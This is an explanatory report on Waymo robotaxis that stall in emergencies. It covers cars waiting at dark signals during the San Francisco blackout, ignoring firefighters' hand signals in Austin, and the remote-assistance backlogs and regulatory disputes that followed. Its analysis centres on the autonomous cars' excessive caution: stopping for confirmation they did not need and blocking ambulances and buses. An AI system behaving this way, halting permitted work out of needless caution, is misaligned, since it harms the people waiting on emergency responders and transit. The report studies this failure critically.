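California and Texas both require drivers to obey traffic signals unless a police officer directs otherwise. A driver should therefore go through a red light if an officer waves them on, and wait at a green light if an officer holds them there.

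A rule that ranks a police officer's directions above traffic signals is easy to write but hard to carry out. The software has to recognize that a person in the road is an officer, interpret the gesture and work out whether it is meant for this car or the one beside it. A traffic light is much easier to interpret because it has a known position on the map and only a few possible states.

Austin's police have complained for years that self-driving cars struggle with people directing traffic. According to The Austin Chronicle, Lieutenant William White told two city council committees in April 2026 that the problem dated back to July 2023 and that the cars obeyed traffic lights more reliably than they obeyed officers.

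The committees were discussing a mass shooting on West Sixth Street in the early hours of March 1. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances and found four or five Waymos lined up at an intersection, with ambulances backing up behind them. Firefighters and police spent several minutes using hand signals to direct the cars to continue south, but the cars moved only after the responders contacted Waymo's remote assistance. Another Waymo had earlier blocked an ambulance on a nearby street and forced it to take a different route. City officials said the earlier blockage did not affect patient care.

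White's explanation doesn't fully account for the cars at the intersection. The traffic light went through several cycles while the firefighters were waving, so a car that only ranked the light above their gestures should have left on the first green. The cars may have detected an emergency scene and stopped for it, or they may have treated the light and the gestures as contradictory and waited for the conflict to end. It isn't clear from the testimony which happened. In either case, ranking the light lower would not have been enough.

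In November 2026 Waymo recalled its fleet over the opposite failure. 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese news report on NHTSA's notice, describes the defect. After first stopping in response to an officer's hand signals, a car might not stay stopped, and could then enter the intersection without permission. The recall covers cars with software older than an update of September 17. Waymo linked it to one collision, in which a car followed an officer's directions and something then temporarily obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal. The company finished updating the cars on November 6, about two weeks before it announced the recall. (It had no finished remedy for the closed freeway lanes that it made the subject of a second recall the same day.)

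Here the car moved when it should have stayed stopped. Neither account includes what the traffic light showed, but a green light is the most likely reason for a planner to set off after losing track of the officer. If so, obeying the signal to the letter put the car in danger, whereas obeying the solid line behind the delivery van would only have delayed it. Making the car more assertive would not have prevented the collision.

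The ranking may have been correct. If the planner put the officer above the light but considered only what the sensors detected at that moment, the officer's command would have disappeared when a passing truck hid the officer, leaving the light as the highest-ranked instruction. Software can remember the command, as a human driver would, by storing it until the officer cancels it, but then it needs a rule for when the officer drives away without waving anyone on. The robotaxi stalls at an open intersection if the command never expires, while a 20-second limit could lead to the same collision again if a slow truck hides the officer for longer than that.

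Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* raises two more difficulties. The person waving a car through a red light may not be an officer, and an officer's detour may lead onto a highway that the robotaxi isn't allowed to use. A sensible policy would be to stop for almost anyone who signals a stop, but to require much better evidence before obeying a signal to go, because stopping for an impostor delays the car, while running a red light for one could kill somebody. But this policy could also leave a line of robotaxis standing in front of real firefighters who are waving them on, as happened in Austin. If the planner can't distinguish the two situations, a person has to decide, and an ambulance behind the car has to wait for the reply.

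## Stopping to ask a human: the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

When a robotaxi can't decide what to do, it can ask remote assistance staff, who normally reply in seconds. On December 20, 2025, a power failure in San Francisco darkened so many traffic lights that Waymo's staff fell behind on requests. Some of its cars waited at intersections while buses, fire engines and other traffic backed up behind them.

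Waymo's cars were already programmed to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, as human drivers in California must. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's first detailed account of the outage, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The trouble came from an extra step at some of those signals, where the car sent a request for a person to confirm that it could go and waited for the answer.

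### What happens when a car asks for confirmation

When a robotaxi sees no color on a traffic light, the light may have lost power, or glare may be hiding a working signal. If the car mistakes a working red light for a dead one, it will stop, then drive into cross traffic that has a green. To avoid this, it stops and asks a human for confirmation.

Waymo described the process in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). A car sends a request when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help, even if it could confidently go on without an answer. Waymo's system passes the request to an available assistant certified for that type of question. Transmission typically takes about 150 milliseconds each way for assistants in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines, so nearly all of the wait is for a person to become available, look at the scene and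 enter an answer. The assistant then takes the next request, which may come from a different car.

Some questions are simple, such as whether anyone is in the car or whether the interior is clean. For harder ones, the remote assistant can suggest a path around an obstacle. At a dark signal, the assistant checks that it is safe and appropriate for the car to go through the intersection. Waymo's staff do not steer the car remotely. Waymo has a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training. Tesla allows its staff to drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies.

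Waymo designs its software to reject an assistant's suggested path if it is unsafe, and gives the example of a car that waited to follow a path because a cyclist was about to ride into it. But Markey's report cites a federal investigation of a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. A car can check a suggested path against what its sensors detect, but it is less likely to catch a wrong answer to a question it asked because it was unsure.

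Waymo has given two descriptions of what a car does while it waits for a reply. In the letter, the car keeps making its own decisions and resolves the "vast majority" of requests before anyone replies. But Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services, that cars uncertain about an intersection wait until an assistant has dealt with the request. Both descriptions can be true if most requests aren't about intersections. For example, a car that requests help with a traffic cone may get past it before an assistant replies, while a car at a dark signal waits. Waymo's filing doesn't mention a time limit after which the car would go anyway.

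### The afternoon and evening of December 20

A fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo detected some dark traffic signals as early as noon, and says its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours.

The city's records show at least one problem during that time, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a February filing on behalf of the city's transportation, fire, police and emergency departments. Dispatchers sent firefighters to the substation at 2:18 p.m. The first crew arrived two minutes later, found a Waymo blocking traffic, and had to move it to make room for the units that followed.

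Around 3 p.m., Waymo began returning cars to its depots because some of its facilities had lost power. At about the same time, the city's dispatchers started calling Waymo's hotline for first responders.

Confirmation requests rose well above their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and replies slowed. The sun had just set, which may have made unlit signals harder to recognize, though Waymo attributed the surge to the scale of the outage.

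At 5:14 p.m., dispatchers sent an ambulance to an address near Seventh and Natoma Streets. A disabled Waymo blocked it on the way. City staff called the hotline at 5:28 to have the car moved, and at 5:55 they called again to ask when Waymo's field team would get there. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

Meanwhile, a building caught fire in Chinatown. The first fire crew reached it at 5:36, but a Waymo fully blocking Grant Avenue held up another unit. The city had messaged robotaxi companies at 5:32 to avoid the area, and it sent another message at 5:37. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold at 5:53. At 5:46, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire truck, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

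Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m., nearly an hour after the surge began. At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo manager said the company had not immediately canceled trips and paused the service because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations, The Voice of San Francisco reported. The company also found that PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

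The suspension didn't clear the streets, because cars still had to get to a parking place or a depot, often through more dark intersections. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., and the mayor kept texting Waymo for three hours after the first message. Waymo resumed service the next day, except in areas still without power.

### What the figures count

The city's filing combines its own records with three figures that Waymo had disclosed two weeks earlier.

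| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Waymo cars that spent time in the outage area, noon to 11 p.m. | 829 |
| Stoppage events in that area | 1,593 |
| Share of those events that ended without manual retrieval | 96% |
| Robotaxi incidents reported to the city, 2 p.m. to midnight | 42 |
| Robotaxi incidents reported on the previous Saturday | 6 |
| City calls to Waymo's hotline, about 3 to 8 p.m. | 31 |
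| Longest time one city employee spent on the hotline | 53 minutes |

People often misread the second figure, 1,593 events, as a number of cars. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, and a New York Times article reprinted as The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) put it at nearly 1,600. But Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and only 829 of them entered the outage area. Even if all 829 stalled, 764 of the events would be repeat stops. Waymo hasn't said how many different cars were involved.

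A stoppage event is a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo argues that only a manual review of each stop can show for certain whether the car needed help. It also says the total may include stops caused by other drivers' erratic behavior, a congested merge or a stationary vehicle ahead. Some of the stops may therefore have been ordinary gridlock that would have held up a human driver too. If all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, there would have been about one for every four or five dark signals crossed. The true rate must be lower, but nobody has published a breakdown.

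The 96 percent figure describes how the stops ended but not how long they lasted. A stop would count as resolved without retrieval even if the car blocked a street for 40 minutes before driving away. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic. It had at first claimed that even the number of stops was confidential. SFCTA counted at least 63 manual retrievals, but some of those cars were parked out of the way.

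The city's count has the opposite weakness, because it includes only incidents that somebody reported with a specific location. Staff merged multiple calls about the same incident into one entry, and they said they often had no time to write down what they saw. Even so, the count of 42 was seven times the previous Saturday's, while 911 calls were only about 40 percent above average, so a busier day alone doesn't explain the increase. In seven of the incidents, Waymos blocked city buses or trains, delaying one by 41 minutes. First responders recorded at least four incidents in which they moved the cars themselves, but Waymo knew of only two.

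The hotline failed along with the cars. The 31 calls took 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, or about five minutes each, and callers spent most of that time on hold. The hotline had also failed during an emergency on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes without an effective response. Waymo dealt with that problem only after the mayor sent a text.

Some of the waits at dark signals were probably excessive. A competent driver would have treated the intersection as a four-way stop and gone when it was clear, and Waymo told the commission that its cars could confidently recognize dead signals in most contexts. If a car already had enough information to cross safely, it gained nothing by waiting several minutes for permission.

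### How a backlog builds

The delay depended on how many assistants were available to answer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that, as of February 17, 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. That figure includes the team that handles crashes, police and towing. It covers only the people working at one time, although the Voice of San Francisco's description of a "cadre" of about 70 could be read as the entire staff. Waymo hasn't published the number on duty on December 20.

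Seventy assistants are enough on an ordinary day if each request is short. If a request takes 30 seconds, to use an illustrative figure, each assistant can handle two a minute, and 70 can handle 140. Waymo was then completing about 400,000 paid rides a week, or 40 a minute on average, so its staff could have handled 3.5 requests per ride.

Now suppose that requests rise to 160 a minute for 15 minutes. Twenty more arrive each minute than the assistants can answer, so 300 are waiting at the end. The next car has to wait for all of those:

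300 ÷ 140 per minute ≈ 2.1 minutes

Demand was only 14 percent above capacity, but a reply that normally took seconds took over two minutes. That wait also passed the 120-second threshold for a stoppage event.

A manager watching response times would have had little warning until demand passed 140 requests a minute. At 130, the standard formula for a queue with random arrivals and varying handling times gives an average wait of under 3 seconds.

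Small changes in staffing or handling time also have a large effect. Each row below assumes 160 requests a minute for 15 minutes.

| Assistants | Time per request | Cleared per minute | Waiting after 15 minutes | Delay for the next car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 25 s | 168 | Few or none | Seconds |
| 70 | 30 s | 140 | 300 | 2.1 min |
| 65 | 30 s | 130 | 450 | 3.5 min |
| 70 | 35 s | 120 | 600 | 5 min |

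An extra five seconds per request more than doubles the delay. Requests probably take longer in a blackout, because the assistant has to judge a crowded intersection where drivers are improvising.

The example probably exaggerates how many requests the dark signals produced. If Waymo's cars crossed about 7,000 of them over 11 hours, they averaged about 11 crossings a minute. Even if the rate was several times higher in the worst hour and every crossing produced a request, the total would not have reached 160 a minute. The surge must have come on top of requests from other cities and from cars stuck in San Francisco's traffic, or far fewer than 70 people must have been free and certified to answer. Either would mean the system had less spare capacity than the headline figure suggests.

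Stopped cars can also generate more requests. A robotaxi waiting at a dark signal blocks the one behind it, which may then request a path around it. Suppose every four requests lead to one more. If the dark signals and everything else produce 120 requests a minute, those lead to 30 more, which lead to 7.5 more, and so on. The total is 120 ÷ (1 − 0.25), or 160 a minute. The assistants could have handled 120 a minute, but 160 exceeds their capacity.

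This happens only once replies are slow, because a car that waits five seconds hardly blocks anyone. With the same 120 requests a minute, the assistants therefore keep up if there is no backlog, but if 300 cars are already waiting and blocking others, the queue keeps growing by 20 a minute even after the original surge is over. It eventually stops growing because waiting cars don't need to send another request, but by then much of the fleet may be standing in the road.

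Waymo has not released the data needed to measure this effect, but about a quarter of the incidents reported to the city involved more than one robotaxi.

### Other explanations

Before Waymo published its account, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested several possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* and made clear that he was speculating.

One explanation was that the outage had cut off wireless communication, so the cars couldn't reach anyone. Axios reported that the outage knocked out cellular networks. Backup batteries at cell sites can run down after a few hours, which would fit with the trouble getting worse toward evening. But a complete loss of contact would have reduced the number of requests reaching Waymo, and the company reported a surge. Waymo also says its cars can continue to a suitable place and pull over if they lose contact. Local gaps in coverage may have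 stranded some cars, but they don't explain the backlog.

Smith also wondered whether the cars had rejected advice from assistants. The cars can do this, and their software might have found no acceptable path through an intersection full of improvising drivers. In that case, more staff would not have helped. Waymo doesn't mention such rejections in its account, and they would not show up in the city's records or the number of stoppage events.

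A third possibility was that Waymo managed the requests badly once there were more than its assistants could handle. Smith had seen inadequate systems for sorting, assigning and reassigning excess requests elsewhere in the industry, and warned that such systems could cause even longer delays than the shortage of staff alone. For example, if an assistant opens a request from a car that has already driven on, cars that are still stuck wait longer. The low rate of crossings and Waymo's later decision to introduce a system for prioritizing problems both make this explanation more plausible.

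Finally, Smith pointed to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Freeing them may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the software and the assistants treat each car separately. Suppose car A is waiting at a dark signal and car B, behind it, requests a path around it. If an assistant responds to B first, B may have to pull into the oncoming lane, whereas confirming that A can go would free both cars.

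These explanations are compatible with Waymo's, and several may have been true at once. Smith urged the company to explain more fully what had happened, and also wants a minimum standard for where a car may come to rest.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main remedy is to let staff mark a region as blacked out, which they can now do, so that cars there send fewer requests about dead signals. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, as saying that in such a region "they don't even need to reach out to remote assistance."

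An invented example shows why this information helps even if the cameras are no better. Suppose the software mistakes one in 1,000 working lights for a dead one, and that on an ordinary day one light in 2,000 is dead. Out of 2 million lights, it will detect the 1,000 dead ones and mistake about 2,000 working ones for dead. Only a third of the lights that look dead are dead, so it makes sense to ask a person. In a blackout where nine lights in ten are dead, the software will detect 9,000 dead lights out of 10,000 and mistake about one working light for dead, so the car can be almost certain without asking.

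The mark has to be removed promptly once the power returns, because any light that still looks dead to a car is then being misread. The mark also doesn't help a car interpret a police officer directing traffic under a dead light. Officers had to direct traffic at some intersections on December 20, and difficulty with officers' signals led to one of Waymo's recalls in November 2026.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It is now adapting them to the size of its fleet. In a small fleet, an unnecessary request takes a few seconds of one person's time. In a large fleet during a blackout, it also delays the response to every car waiting behind it in the queue. The car doesn't factor in that delay when it decides whether to send a request.

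Fewer checks also mean fewer chances to catch a mistake. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told The New York Times that cars often don't detect that they are in trouble, and so don't request help. Waymo's remedy seems reasonably safe in this respect because it removes requests only where the company has independent evidence that the lights are out, which is less risky than making the cars more confident everywhere.

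By January 2026, Waymo had also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. In the queue example, a two-minute delay built up in 15 minutes, so staff would have to act on the alert within minutes. On December 20, they took nearly an hour to suspend the service.

In its reply to Markey, Zoox described a more direct way to protect its assistants. It tracks how busy they are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more staff or transfers requests to another center. Reducing the number of cars is slow if they have to drive through the blackout area to return to their depot, so it has to begin before the queue of requests grows.

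Waymo promised more training for the people who answer the hotline and a line of communication that would stay open throughout large events, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The company also told the city that it had created the system for prioritizing problems, but would not say when it would have more people to respond to them. Waymo has not explained in its published descriptions whether the new system frees cars in the order that would clear the street fastest.

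### Whether later emergencies tested the changes

No outage of similar scale appears to have tested the new software by early December 2026, though two other emergencies in San Francisco tested different parts of Waymo's response.

On July 4, more than 100,000 people gathered on the waterfront for fireworks. Waymo had put an employee in the city's emergency operations center and agreed to limit where people could order its cars. Reports of stalled Waymos still began arriving more than two hours before the show. Some of the cars ran out of battery power. The city could speak to the company directly this time, but that did little good because traffic kept tow trucks from reaching those cars for two hours. The traffic lights had power, so the evening was not a test of the changes to confirmation requests.

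On November 18, 2026, several Waymos caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Stopping for a flood may well have been correct. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), Waymo had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet, then paused service at around 11 a.m. A smaller fleet means fewer cars that can get stuck and fewer requests for human help. But Waymo could prepare for the storm because it was forecast, and it had no such warning of the substation fire.

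## How often robotaxis block traffic, and what regulators require

Most public evidence of how often robotaxis block the road on ordinary days, outside rare events like blackouts and floods, comes from complaints, which cities collect in different ways. California has better data because it requires companies to report when their cars get stuck, but Waymo has fought to keep the details confidential.

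### San Francisco's records

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, began selling driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, at first only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Within months, according to Fortune (2023), city officials wrote to the state that self-driving cars had "interfered with traffic and transit operations." They asked that the cars perform better before the companies expanded.

Stalled robotaxis most disrupted buses and trains, which can't easily steer around a stopped car, as Planetizen's *Driverless Cars Blocking Buses, Traffic in San Francisco* (2023) explains. Wired obtained dashcam footage of eight incidents in which Cruise or Waymo cars blocked city buses. According to The Verge Today's *Robotaxis are blocking bus lanes and delaying riders in San Francisco*, these incidents delayed riders by at least 83 minutes in total, or about ten minutes per incident. These figures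 cover only incidents with footage.

In a separate record, fire department crews had written about 50 reports of interference in 2023 by August 7, or roughly seven a month. City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) sorts them into five types. Only two are about stopped cars, either in the way of crews traveling to an emergency or in the way at a fire station. The other three are about moving cars, such as those that drove into a fire scene. The total therefore overstates how many stalls firefighters reported, though others surely went unreported.

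Most of the early complaints were about Cruise, but monthly complaints about Waymo rose sixfold during 2023, according to San Francisco's transportation agency (SFMTA). That year the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo to sell driverless rides throughout the city with no limit on fleet size. The city objected that the commission had not required Waymo to report how often its cars interfered with traffic. Cruise stopped driving in late 2023 over safety concerns, and General Motors stopped funding the company a year later, so Cruise's record is weak evidence about today's fleets.

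*Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) summarizes more recent records that Fast Company obtained from the city's traffic management center, whose staff deal with blocked buses and trains. Staff first logged these complaints as "unplanned stops" and later created a category called "Driverless Car Incidents." Since 2024, their calls to Waymo about such incidents have averaged about 20 minutes, with no sign of getting shorter. A street may have stayed blocked for longer than the call if a car still had to be fetched afterwards. Waymo told Fast Company that it was developing ways to work more smoothly with transit staff.

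The best available estimate of the rate on an ordinary day comes from Saturday, December 13, 2025, which the city used as a comparison for the blackout a week later. The city found six reported incidents involving robotaxis that day. Waymo had about 1,000 cars there, so that is roughly one report for every 170 cars. One day is a tiny sample, and some of the six incidents may not have blocked traffic.

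In 2024, Waymo's cars in San Francisco got 589 parking tickets and 124 tickets for obstructing traffic, according to *Waymo's Robotaxis Racked Up $65,000 In Fines Just In San Francisco* (Dnistran, 2025). Waymo reports that its cars drove about 13.5 million miles there that year without a human driver, or about 109,000 miles per obstruction ticket. This rate is a poor measure of hesitation, because a car can also get an obstruction ticket for stopping in a traffic lane to let a passenger out, and it will almost never get one for hesitating for a minute at a left turn.

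### Austin's log

Austin has kept a public log of self-driving car incidents since July 2023. City staff compile it from other departments' reports and calls to the 311 service line, and update it weekly. They do not check whether the reports are accurate, and they leave out incidents reported only on social media, according to the City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles*.

Axios' *Austin residents and first responders report issues with robotaxis* (2024) reported that the log had 73 complaints by December 2024, 53 about Cruise and 19 about Waymo. Fire and police officials had made 31 of them. KVUE, a local television station, reported a slightly later total of 75, including 22 near collisions, 8 collisions and 7 cases in which cars ignored police directions. If these categories don't overlap, the remaining 38 cover everything else, including blocked roads.

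Only 21 of the 75 incidents happened in 2024, after Cruise had left. By March 2026 the total had reached 230, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), an increase of about 10 a month, compared with fewer than 2 a month in 2024. By then Waymo had opened its Austin service to Uber's customers, and other companies had brought in cars. There is no published mileage for Austin covering the same months, so we can't tell whether each car was causing more incidents or there were just more cars.

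### What complaints miss

A comparison from the blackout suggests that city logs miss most incidents. San Francisco recorded 42 robotaxi incidents during the blackout, while Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, or about 38 stops for every report. If the same ratio applied on December 13, that day's six reports would correspond to about 230 stops. The true number was probably lower, because people have more time to report a stalled car when there is no blackout. It could be anywhere from a handful to a couple of hundred, a range far too wide for judging a fleet.

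The other comparison is from Austin, where the city recorded two collisions involving self-driving cars in 2024, while The Texas Tribune counted just under two dozen in federal data. The federal data should be much more complete because companies must report collisions to the federal government. If the city missed most collisions, it probably missed an even larger share of stalls, which leave no damage and often end before anyone reports them.

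Logs can also overstate the problem, because a stopped car with nobody inside attracts attention and is easy to film. And they don't show whether the car blocked the street for 30 seconds or an hour.

None of these records includes a count of blockages by human drivers, who double-park, break down and stop in bus lanes every day, and may well do so more often per mile than robotaxis. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told Fast Company that robotaxis "impose burdens on other road users that are not there with human drivers," though he allowed that the benefits might outweigh them. For example, a bus driver blocked by a Waymo car has to ask a dispatcher to phone the company, instead of shouting at the driver to move. A fair comparison would need the minutes of blocked road per million miles for both groups, perhaps from cameras on buses, which record every obstruction regardless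 of who caused it.

### Well-known stops of 2026, by cause

Press reports also group overly cautious driving with driving that wasn't cautious enough. According to SFist (2026), a CNN investigation found hundreds of incidents involving Waymo's cars, including some that froze in place and others that drove into construction zones and flooded streets. Excessive caution was only one cause of even the stops that drew the most attention in 2026.

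| Event | What is known about the cause | Excessive caution? |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo blocks an ambulance in Austin, March 1 | It had stopped for a passenger | Probably not |
| Four or five Waymos ignore hand signals in Austin, same night | They moved after responders called remote assistance | Yes |
| Two Waymos stay put at a green light, May | Nothing published | Unknown |
| Waymos with flat batteries in San Francisco, July 4 | They ran out of power | No |
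| Other Waymos stuck in San Francisco, July 4 | Crowds, traffic and road closures | Perhaps in part |

The Austin ambulance was on its way to a mass shooting when a Waymo blocked it. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) reports that the car was picking up a passenger. A human taxi driver might have stopped there too, but would have moved after seeing the ambulance. Within two minutes of arriving, a police officer got into the Waymo and drove it into a parking garage.

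The cars that ignored hand signals a few minutes later meet both parts of the test for excessive caution, regardless of why the software kept them stopped. A careful driver would have followed the firefighters' directions, and ambulances were backing up behind the cars.

A video posted on May 20 shows two Waymos stopped at a green light. A driver stuck between them said she had been there for 50 minutes and about ten light cycles, and had called 911, according to Motor1. That would be five minutes per cycle, which is very long for a traffic light, so at least one of her figures is probably rough. The cars could have been waiting for remote assistance or for each other, or they could have had a fault.

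On July 4, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). Others later stopped in traffic lanes and trapped the city's shuttle buses. Gazetteer SF reported that Waymo blamed unplanned road closures in part. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote that the cars had struggled even before the show, as the numbers of vehicles and pedestrians grew. This may have been hesitation, since a car programmed to keep a wide margin around every pedestrian has little room to move in a crowd. But human drivers were stuck too, and nobody has published an analysis that separates the cars' own delays from the general gridlock. At least two Waymos also drove over fireworks lit in the road that weekend, and one caught fire, according to The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove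 into fireworks on July 4* (2026).

When several robotaxis are lined up, one car's hesitation can cause a long blockage. Sam Gebler, the president of San Francisco's firefighters' union, said that when the first car in a line doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights." A log that counts such a line as one incident doesn't show how many cars were in it.

### The dispute over stoppage data

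Records that could answer many of these questions already exist. In 2024 the Public Utilities Commission ordered companies to report each "stoppage event," according to Highways News' *California strengthens driverless reporting detail requirements*. The reports were meant to show the public how interruptions affect safety, but the public has seen very little of them.

At a commission conference on January 9, 2026, officials asked Waymo how many of its cars had stalled in the blackout. Waymo declined to say, citing trade secrets, and a union disputed that claim, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three days later, the judge in the case, Robert Mason, told companies that would not answer publicly to file a motion for confidential treatment by January 30 (Mason, 2026, *E-Mail Ruling Party Responses to Questions from January 6, 2026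 E-Mail Ruling*). Waymo then released its totals for the blackout, but not the length or location of each stop. It argues that raw counts can mislead unless an expert reviews each stop.

San Francisco replied on February 13 that the stops happen on public roads and that the city needs their number, duration and location to plan for emergencies. Several long stops near one fire station, for example, would be a good reason to keep robotaxis off that block. SFMTA asked the commission to decide in advance which kinds of data are public. It warned that ride-hailing companies had been litigating similar claims for more than a decade.

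Some of Waymo's data could help a competitor. A full list of stops with exact times and places might reveal where demand is highest, and the number of staff per car is useful to anyone planning a rival service. The case for keeping the length of a blockage secret seems much weaker, since anyone on the sidewalk could have timed it. If raw counts mislead, the remedy is to publish more about each stop, including the result of any review. After a delay of a few months, the commission could release the duration, nearest intersection and general cause of every stop, along with the miles driven, which would give cities most of what they need while revealing very little to competitors.

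As far as public documents show, the California Public Utilities Commission had not decided by early December whether to make stoppage data public. Commissioner Matthew Baker set out the issues for the wider rulemaking on April 14, and commission papers from August describe the rulemaking as still open. In September the commission issued a proposed decision that includes reporting and safety protocols for purpose-built robotaxis.

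On August 14, California Public Utilities Commission staff approved Waymo's updated safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). San Francisco had told the commission that companies cooperate best with cities while a permit decision is pending. If that is right, the approval reduced the city's leverage.

### Rules for emergencies in California

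In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles decides where driverless cars may operate, and the Public Utilities Commission regulates the passenger service. Regulators can also act against a single type of driving, such as freeway trips. *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets* (Weaver, 2026) reports that Waymo suspended its freeway rides in November after California regulators intervened.

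The main law on blocked emergency crews is AB 1777. It lets police officers send a company a notice of noncompliance when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. It also covers communication with first responders, and geofences, digital boundaries marking areas that cars must stay out of. From July 1, 2026, companies must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds, according to The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site. The Department of Motor Vehicles planned to introduce its new rules the same month.

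The 30-second rule should be fairly cheap to meet. During the blackout, San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo 31 times in five hours and spent most of the call time on hold. If calls arrived at random and each took five minutes of work, three people with no other duties could have answered about 98 percent of them immediately. Waymo would need more people than that, because police officers and other cities also call and calls come in bursts during emergencies, but still few for a company of its size.

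Even if the company answers quickly, the street stays blocked until the car is moved. SFMTA says firefighters first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If staff can't reposition the car remotely, the company may release control so that a firefighter can drive it away. Each failed step takes a crew member away from the emergency. According to SFCTA, city officials said at a March 2026 hearing that removing the cars was not their job, and Waymo agreed that it relied too much on first responders.

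Geofences prevent some of these encounters, but only if companies set them up quickly and make them large enough. Austin expects companies to keep their cars about 1,000 feet from a major emergency. On the night of the shooting, Waymo's geofence was slow to go up and much smaller than that, officials told two city council committees in April, according to The Austin Chronicle. A geofence also causes some detours and canceled rides, and it does little about a car that is already inside and can't find a way out.

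A California bill, SB 1246, would go further by setting requirements for remote assistants, local incident technicians and manual override systems (California Senate Committee on Transportation, *Autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Technicians would be the most expensive part because a company would need them in every area it serves, but they could take over work that firefighters now do. The officer in Austin could drive the Waymo away only because it had a steering wheel, so manual override will matter more as companies introduce cars without one.

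### Texas and federal proposals

Texas has barred its cities from regulating self-driving cars since 2017. Since the end of May 2026, a 2025 law has required companies to have authorization from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to carry passengers without a driver. Companies must certify in writing that their cars can obey traffic law and supply a plan for how emergency crews should deal with the cars. The department can suspend or revoke an authorization.

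This lets Texas act against a company whose cars repeatedly block ambulances. But the certification is easy for a company to make and is weak evidence of how its cars will drive. Waymo could have made the same certification before its cars illegally passed school buses in Austin, for which the school district issued at least 25 citations. Texas's main requirements also don't include a public count of stalls, so the state may have to rely on complaints such as those in Austin's log.

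In Congress, the proposed AV Safety Data Act would require companies to publish their driverless mileage, unplanned stops and incidents of blocking emergency vehicles, according to SFCTA. Cities could then compare companies and calculate how often these incidents happen per mile, which they can't do from their own records. Companies already record this data, so the main drawbacks for them would be embarrassment and perhaps the loss of some commercial secrecy. Another bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would also require more data but could limit what states and cities may regulate.

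Federal regulators have become less willing to accept the argument that these failures are unusual. In July 2026, one regulator wrote that "emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases,'" Entrepreneur reported.

### Emergency plans that grow with the fleet

San Francisco wants the state to require an emergency plan from every company, with stricter requirements for larger fleets and service areas. Companies would have to consult the city on the plan, test it in joint exercises and update it whenever they expanded.

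The blackout shows why larger fleets need more recovery crews. Up to 64 of the stops required someone to retrieve the car in person, or about one for every 13 cars in the affected area. If one crew can recover one car an hour, clearing 64 cars within five hours takes 13 crews. At the same rate, a fleet three times as large would need about 39 crews on the same evening. Keeping that many on standby for a rare event would be expensive, so a company might prefer to show that fewer of its cars would get stuck. A good rule would accept either approach. It would also have to account for blocked roads, since tow trucks took two hours to reach some of the cars on July 4.

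Lurie asked the state for something similar in July. He wants companies to prove that their cars can cope with large crowds and changing traffic patterns before deploying them. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported other major events, including the NBA All-Star Weekend and World Cup games. Those events provide relevant experience with crowds, but organizers announce them months ahead, and a company can't prepare for an earthquake in the same way.

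### A minimum standard for where a car may stop

Bryant Walker Smith has argued for four years that SAE should add a minimum standard to its definition of a minimal risk condition, or safe stop. On some readings, a car stopped in a busy traffic lane meets the current definition.

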